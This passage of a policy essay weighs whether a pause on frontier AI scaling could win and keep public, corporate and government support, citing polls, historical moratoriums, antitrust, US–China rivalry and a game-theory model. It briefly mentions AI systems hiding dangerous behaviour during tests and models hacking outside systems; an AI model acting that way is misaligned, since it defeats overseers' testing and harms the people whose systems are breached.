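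TrueDot also ran an experiment showing how easily the way a question is asked can exaggerate an issue's importance to voters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Many people will say that something didn't matter if the question makes that easy. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. NBC's 56% may well be too high for the same reason.

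Christian Britschgi, writing in Reason, thinks that people who cite the 3% are missing the point, because in 2024 nobody would have named data centres as their top issue, and much of the anger about them is about electricity prices, which pollsters count under the cost of living. He also acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggests this happened because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so attacking them no longer set a candidate apart.

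Party loyalty outweighed opposition to data centres for many voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their community, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Lundry concludes that data centres were a real issue but not the main one, which fits the evidence better than calling them either the main issue or no issue at all.

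A pause on training is probably less salient to voters than data centres, because it involves no visible building and doesn't affect electricity bills, though none of these surveys asked about a pause. If few people vote on the basis of AI policy, few will punish a government for delaying a model they have never used. But the government also could not count on the public to do much to defend the pause if companies and investors set out to end it.

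### Votes against data centres

Local opposition to data centres is the best example of Americans giving something up to restrict AI. A town that turns down a data centre loses construction work and tax revenue. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 41 measures and 40 wins. Five of the measures Ballotpedia counted were complete bans. Seven towns in Maine voted on moratoriums or pauses, which passed with an average of 74% of the vote.

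In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Candidates also took up the issue. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising to halt new data centre approvals, and Democrats with similarly hard positions won in Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

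Opposition has also grown quickly. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home in October, up from 28% in January. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) had already found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their local area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed.

But most of these people were not voting to slow down AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among the concerns. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders,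 2026) reports that the share of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year.

A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters makes the local motive clearer. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Someone who wanted to slow AI would have no reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to one in Texas. Similarly, MAGA supporters in the CNBC poll mostly wanted AI development to continue but opposed a data centre within ten miles of home by 40% to 29%.

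These votes also fit badly with the benefits argument, because companies use data centres to run existing models as well as to train new ones. If enough towns refuse data centres, companies will have fewer places to put chips, and the AI that people already use will become slower or more expensive. A scaling pause would do nearly the opposite, since chips now used for training could serve customers instead. Residents of a town that bans data centres can also keep using chatbots, because the computers can be in another state. The votes therefore show that many Americans will turn down jobs and tax revenue to prevent something they dislike, but not that they would give up better AI.

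### Restraints that lasted and restraints that eroded

Human cloning is the favorite example of people who support a pause. Scientists announced the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, in 1997. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and nearly thirty years later nobody is known to have produced one. But hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and people who couldn't conceive had other treatments. Cloning shows that a restraint can last when almost nobody has to give up something they want, but far more people want better AI than wanted cloned children.

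Genetically modified crops in Europe are a closer match, because restricting them cost some people money. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998 and began again only in 2004, under pressure from the United States and other exporters. Since 2015 its member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and most have done so. Farmers in Spain and Portugal grow one type of modified maize, and the rest of the EU grows practically none. Yet European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya. Shoppers could therefore support the restrictions without paying much more for meat, and most of the loss fell on seed companies and on farmers who might have wanted the new varieties.

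An ordinary user would experience a scaling pause in roughly the same way, keeping a familiar product and going without a new one. The comparison is less reassuring in other ways. A modified crop usually looks and tastes much like an ordinary one, whereas anyone who saw a much better AI model working abroad would notice the difference. The European restrictions are also loosening for newer techniques. In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

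Germany went further and closed reactors that were already running. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster, Angela Merkel's government shut the country's oldest reactors for a three-month review. Months earlier it had voted to keep German reactors open for longer. By the summer parliament had decided to close all of them by the end of 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then pushed up energy prices, and the government delayed the final closures by a few months. It shut the last three reactors in April 2023, although polls suggested that most Germans thought this was a mistake. Germany had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement, and Germans could still buy electricity from other sources. Even so, the case counts against the idea that a restraint ends as soon as people start to feel its drawbacks.

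Other restraints ended quickly. The biologists' 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments ended the next year because it had achieved its purpose. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. In 2018 the French government cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by drivers, many of whom had no practical alternative to their cars.

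Rivals broke the 1958 test moratorium, and the French tax failed because people could see what it cost them and had no good substitute for what it taxed. A scaling pause would be vulnerable to rivals in much the same way. But for most users, the model they already use would be a good substitute for the next one, so a revolt like the French one seems less likely as long as the pause leaves existing tools alone. People who are seriously ill are the clearest exception.

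### Barnett's opposite worry

Matthew Barnett, who compared pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, worried in 2023 that people might accept a pause too readily. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. They might openly pass an indefinite ban, keep extending a temporary one as Germany did, or write safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

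Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. A dangerous system might behave well in every test and hide what it would do later. He doubts that companies required to prove safety strictly could do so even within decades. Compute overhang would grow each year, giving a government afraid of a sudden jump in capability another reason to wait. People with other motives would also support extending the pause. For example, workers who supported it to protect their jobs would still want it after safety researchers were satisfied.

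His examples are more mixed than this suggests. Besides the cases that became permanent, he lists the recombinant DNA pause, a 2014 halt to funding for gain-of-function research and a partial halt to genetic screening, all of which the authorities lifted fairly soon. He counts the 1958 test moratorium as lasting because a treaty later banned tests above ground, but the moratorium collapsed after three years and underground testing went on for decades. These examples are a reason to take the possibility of an endless pause seriously, but they don't show that pauses usually become permanent.

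Still, the distinction between losing a tool and missing a better one supports Barnett as well as the people he disagrees with. If users barely notice the absence of a model they have never tried, they will put up with a pause, but for the same reason they will keep putting up with it after it has stopped being useful. Customers are likely to complain about a bad product, but a patient who dies because a pause prevented a drug from being discovered won't have known there was anything to complain about.

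Public acceptance could still fade during a long pause, because enforcement would have to get stricter every year as chips and algorithms improved. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for several decades would eventually require something close to a global police state. People would notice inspections of ordinary computers far more than a limit on training runs at a few large companies.

The critic and Barnett may each be right about a different kind of pause. If one country stopped alone, its people could watch foreigners use better models, and what they were missing would become more obvious with every release. A pause by all the leading countries would be much harder to arrange, but easier for the public to live with because nobody would have a better model. It would also be the kind most likely to continue after it was no longer needed.

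## Whether governments, rival companies and investors would let a slowdown happen

A slowdown might not happen even if a lasting majority supported it. A handful of companies decide what to train, and so far no government has made them stop. Voters rank AI well below prices as a concern, so politicians risk little by ignoring their views on it. A company that slowed down could lose customers to its competitors, and a president who ordered a slowdown could be blamed if China got ahead.

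### Competition between companies

A company that pauses alone keeps its existing models while its competitors improve theirs. Customers can switch chatbots or coding tools fairly easily, and a company that is a few months ahead would lose its lead if it stopped for half a year. So even if every company preferred a general slowdown, each might still refuse to go first.

Anthropic took this view in *When AI Builds Itself* (4 June 2026). It warned that recursive self-improvement might be possible within two years, and wanted the leading laboratories to have some way of slowing or pausing together. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic attached strict conditions. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time and be able to verify that the others had stopped. In practice, both the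 United States and China would have to take part. Anthropic argued that a laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a company can train a model inside a private data centre without outsiders noticing, whereas inspectors can count missile silos. Anthropic pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of each other's missiles, but conceded that AI would be harder to check. Fudan University adds that no agreement could cover all of the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that also work on AI. That matters less for a pause on scaling, because very few organisations can spend $500 million on the compute for one training run, but it would matter more in a long pause, as better algorithms made such runs cheaper.

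Critics also doubted Anthropic's motives. Altman had previously called the company's approach "fear-based marketing". Three days before the report, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, shortly after a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the report, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The releases were consistent with the report, since Anthropic never offered to stop alone. But a company gives up very little by promising to pause once its rivals and two hostile governments have agreed to do the same. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November is better evidence of sincerity, because the company began it without waiting for anyone else.

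Amodei believes competition can spread caution as well as haste. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well work for testing or publishing risk reports, which a company can add without giving up its products, but a pause would harm a company far more than losing a few recruits would. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has the most influence over other companies when it leads the field, but that staying in the lead speeds the field up.

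### The lawsuit and the antitrust exemption

Companies that slow down together may also break US antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply because this usually leaves customers with worse products or higher prices. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Within days, on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

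Courts normally want evidence of an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one. But if public remarks can lead to a lawsuit, company lawyers will be nervous about private meetings where rivals discuss when to train their next models.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, but Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because they fit different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share a method for detecting deception in models without restricting supply, but agreeing to postpone their next models clearly restricts it. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

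With guidance, companies would know which arrangements the government would challenge, but customers could still sue. Congress could block those suits with an exemption, though that would let a few very rich companies decide together how hard to compete. A law ordering every frontier company to wait would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer legislation to a voluntary pact, but only a weak reason to reject a slowdown.

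### Trump, China and the White House accord

A law to slow AI development would need a president willing to sign it, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and he opposes slowing down because he thinks China would benefit. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, which lets it describe any slowdown in American AI as a strategic danger. On 29 September, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

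How much China would gain from a slowdown depends partly on how far behind it is. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). At METR's doubling rate for the length of tasks models can handle, a model three months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best models can, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long.

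Both estimates compare models that people outside the companies can test. American companies sometimes hold their strongest models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, so the true gap may be wider. If all American progress stopped while China's continued at full speed, a six-week halt would use up about half of a three-month lead, and a one-year halt would put China in front on either estimate. Chinese companies might slow down somewhat without new American models to learn from, but it would be rash to rely on that.

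Trump's argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but much weaker against Amodei's proposal that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The small lead also weakens the case for American companies racing now and pausing later, because three months is not much time to make a dangerous system safe.

Instead of a slowdown, the administration has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and the accord is not about superhuman systems in particular. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should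 set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

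The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord includes a line about possibly making these measures law later, but for now it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much compute it may use. An outside auditor could report that a company's controls had failed, but only the company could then decide to stop training. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). Amodei signed the pact and called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"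 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside OpenAI had already raised the alarm, and a board committee would help only if it was willing to overrule the executives.

Three days before the signing, the United States and China had announced their own agreement after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according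 to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

China and the United States have announced that they will hold talks and set up a hotline. They have not defined an incident, required each other to report one or limited training. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs, though Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control. The hotline falls far short of a joint pause, but it may be useful if a pause ever becomes possible, because governments that want to verify each other's promises need officials who already know one another. A serious accident could also make both sides want more than a hotline.

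### Could a pause be in each country's interest?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that whether a country does better by racing can depend on what the other country does. People who think a joint pause is impossible often assume that each country does better by racing regardless. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

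In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning the race safely;
- 1 − *W* for losing it safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage (if *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing);
- −*C* for both states if the winner loses control of its system.

A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, compared with no chance if it wins while pausing. But racing improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on σ, a measure of how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. With equally matched states and a σ of 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

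A state gains nothing by breaking a joint pause as long as:

risk from racing × (1 + *C*) ≥ *W* × share of its wins that it owes to racing

In this example, racing accounts for 32 of the 82 percentage points, or 39% of the wins. If the winner takes everything, the condition becomes 0.15 × (1 + *C*) ≥ 0.39, so *C* must be at least 1.6. Losing control would have to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, with both measured against losing a safe race.

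Keeping a joint pause is easier than starting one alone, because a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning. The model's formulas give these thresholds for equally matched states:

| Assumptions | Both race | Both pause, but only if they trust each other | Both pause in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
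| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

A pause is easier to sustain when the loser still gets something, or when neither side is sure how to win. In an uneven race, the two states become willing to pause at different values of *C*. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Once *C* passes about 1.4, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the state behind will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. If the United States has a clear lead, China may therefore be the harder country to persuade.

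Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as the crucial variable, and their argument does fail if losing control is hardly worse than losing the race. But the result depends just as much on how they define a pause. In their payoffs, a state that pauses can still win the race, and winning is then perfectly safe. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence and loses nothing through the delay. Their pause is therefore closer to a promise to build superintelligence carefully than to a halt.

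The conclusion changes if pausing means stopping. Suppose again that the states are equally matched and the winner takes everything, and that each values the status quo at 0.5, halfway between losing and winning safely. A state that broke a joint halt would then be certain to win, so *C* would have to be at least 2.3 to deter it, up from 1.6. No value of *C* would make it worthwhile for a state to stop while its rival raced, because it would give up its own chance of winning and face the same 15% risk from the rival's system. A real halt could still be in both states' interest, but only if each could check that the other had stopped, so Anthropic was right to insist on verification.

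Roussel and colleagues cite the AI safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. They present these as steady progress, although Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. They also acknowledge that treating a country as one rational player leaves out its internal politics. For example, a president who faces an election every four years may reject a pause that would benefit the country over twenty years.

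### Whether a slowdown would cause a recession

AI companies and their suppliers now make up a large part of the stock market, and some people fear that slowing them down would set off a wider downturn. The direct effect of less construction would probably be modest. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. An economy growing at an ordinary 2% a year adds 0.3% in about two months. The effect is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms because most of the money goes on imports. A sudden stop would therefore hurt foreign chip makers as well as American builders. But a scaling pause need not stop construction, since companies would still want data centres to run existing models.

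The greater danger is financial. The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI is adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

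Many of those expected profits would come from models that don't exist yet. A government that announced a long pause would give investors good reason to sell, even if every data centre stayed busy. Falling share prices would make households poorer and new borrowing more expensive, and lenders might discover that several of their borrowers depended on one another. Furman's figures measure only what the boom has added so far, and a crash could take away more than that. A recession is possible, though a short, well-announced slowdown seems unlikely to cause one.

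Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the same exposure grows with every year of delay. If the cloud companies kept borrowing at the 2026 rate, they would add about $600 billion of bonds over two more years, before repayments. A government that is afraid to upset investors now would then have more reason to be. Investors could also lose money without a slowdown, if AI earns less than they hope. The reply is persuasive as long as debt grows faster than AI revenue. If revenue catches up, companies will be better able to survive a pause later than they are today.

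More shareholders would also mean more people with a reason to oppose a pause. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make caution harder. Private investors can also push for speed, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

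### Who should set the pace

Karpf would not leave the decision to the companies. He accepts that Amodei probably means everything he writes, but notes that Anthropic has not postponed going public despite Amodei's worry. In his view, each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and the company could revise any of them that got in its way.

Karpf's most specific criticism is of the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited to work inside the company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before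 the energy company collapsed in 2001.

The law that Amodei proposed in November would make evaluators compulsory, which addresses part of this criticism. It could also settle how evaluators are paid, for instance by charging every frontier company a fee and having a public agency hire them. Karpf would still object to letting the industry shape the rules it has to follow. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

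Other critics fear that a pause would give too much power to the leading companies. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using talk of danger to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether the company wanted to halt the competition or to slow its rivals while it regrouped.

Whether a pause would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on its rules. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would favour the largest companies, because many smaller ones couldn't afford it. A ceiling on capability would have nearly the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to stop there while everyone else caught up. Open-weight developers that are three months behind could reach the ceiling in about three months. Customers could then choose among several similar models at falling prices, which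 would give the leading companies good commercial reasons to dislike a ceiling.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about government power. Roussel and colleagues quote its objection that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". OpenAI, by contrast, argued in June that democratically elected governments, not any single company, should set the pace of AI. Elections are a good reason to prefer governments, but officials could still misuse the power to stop a company's training.

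Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon illustrates that risk. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 a presidential directive told federal agencies to suspend their use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, estimating that the restriction would reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars. If the administration could also have halted training, it would have had much more leverage over the company. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the conditions for a halt into law, applying them to every frontier company and letting courts review each order quickly.
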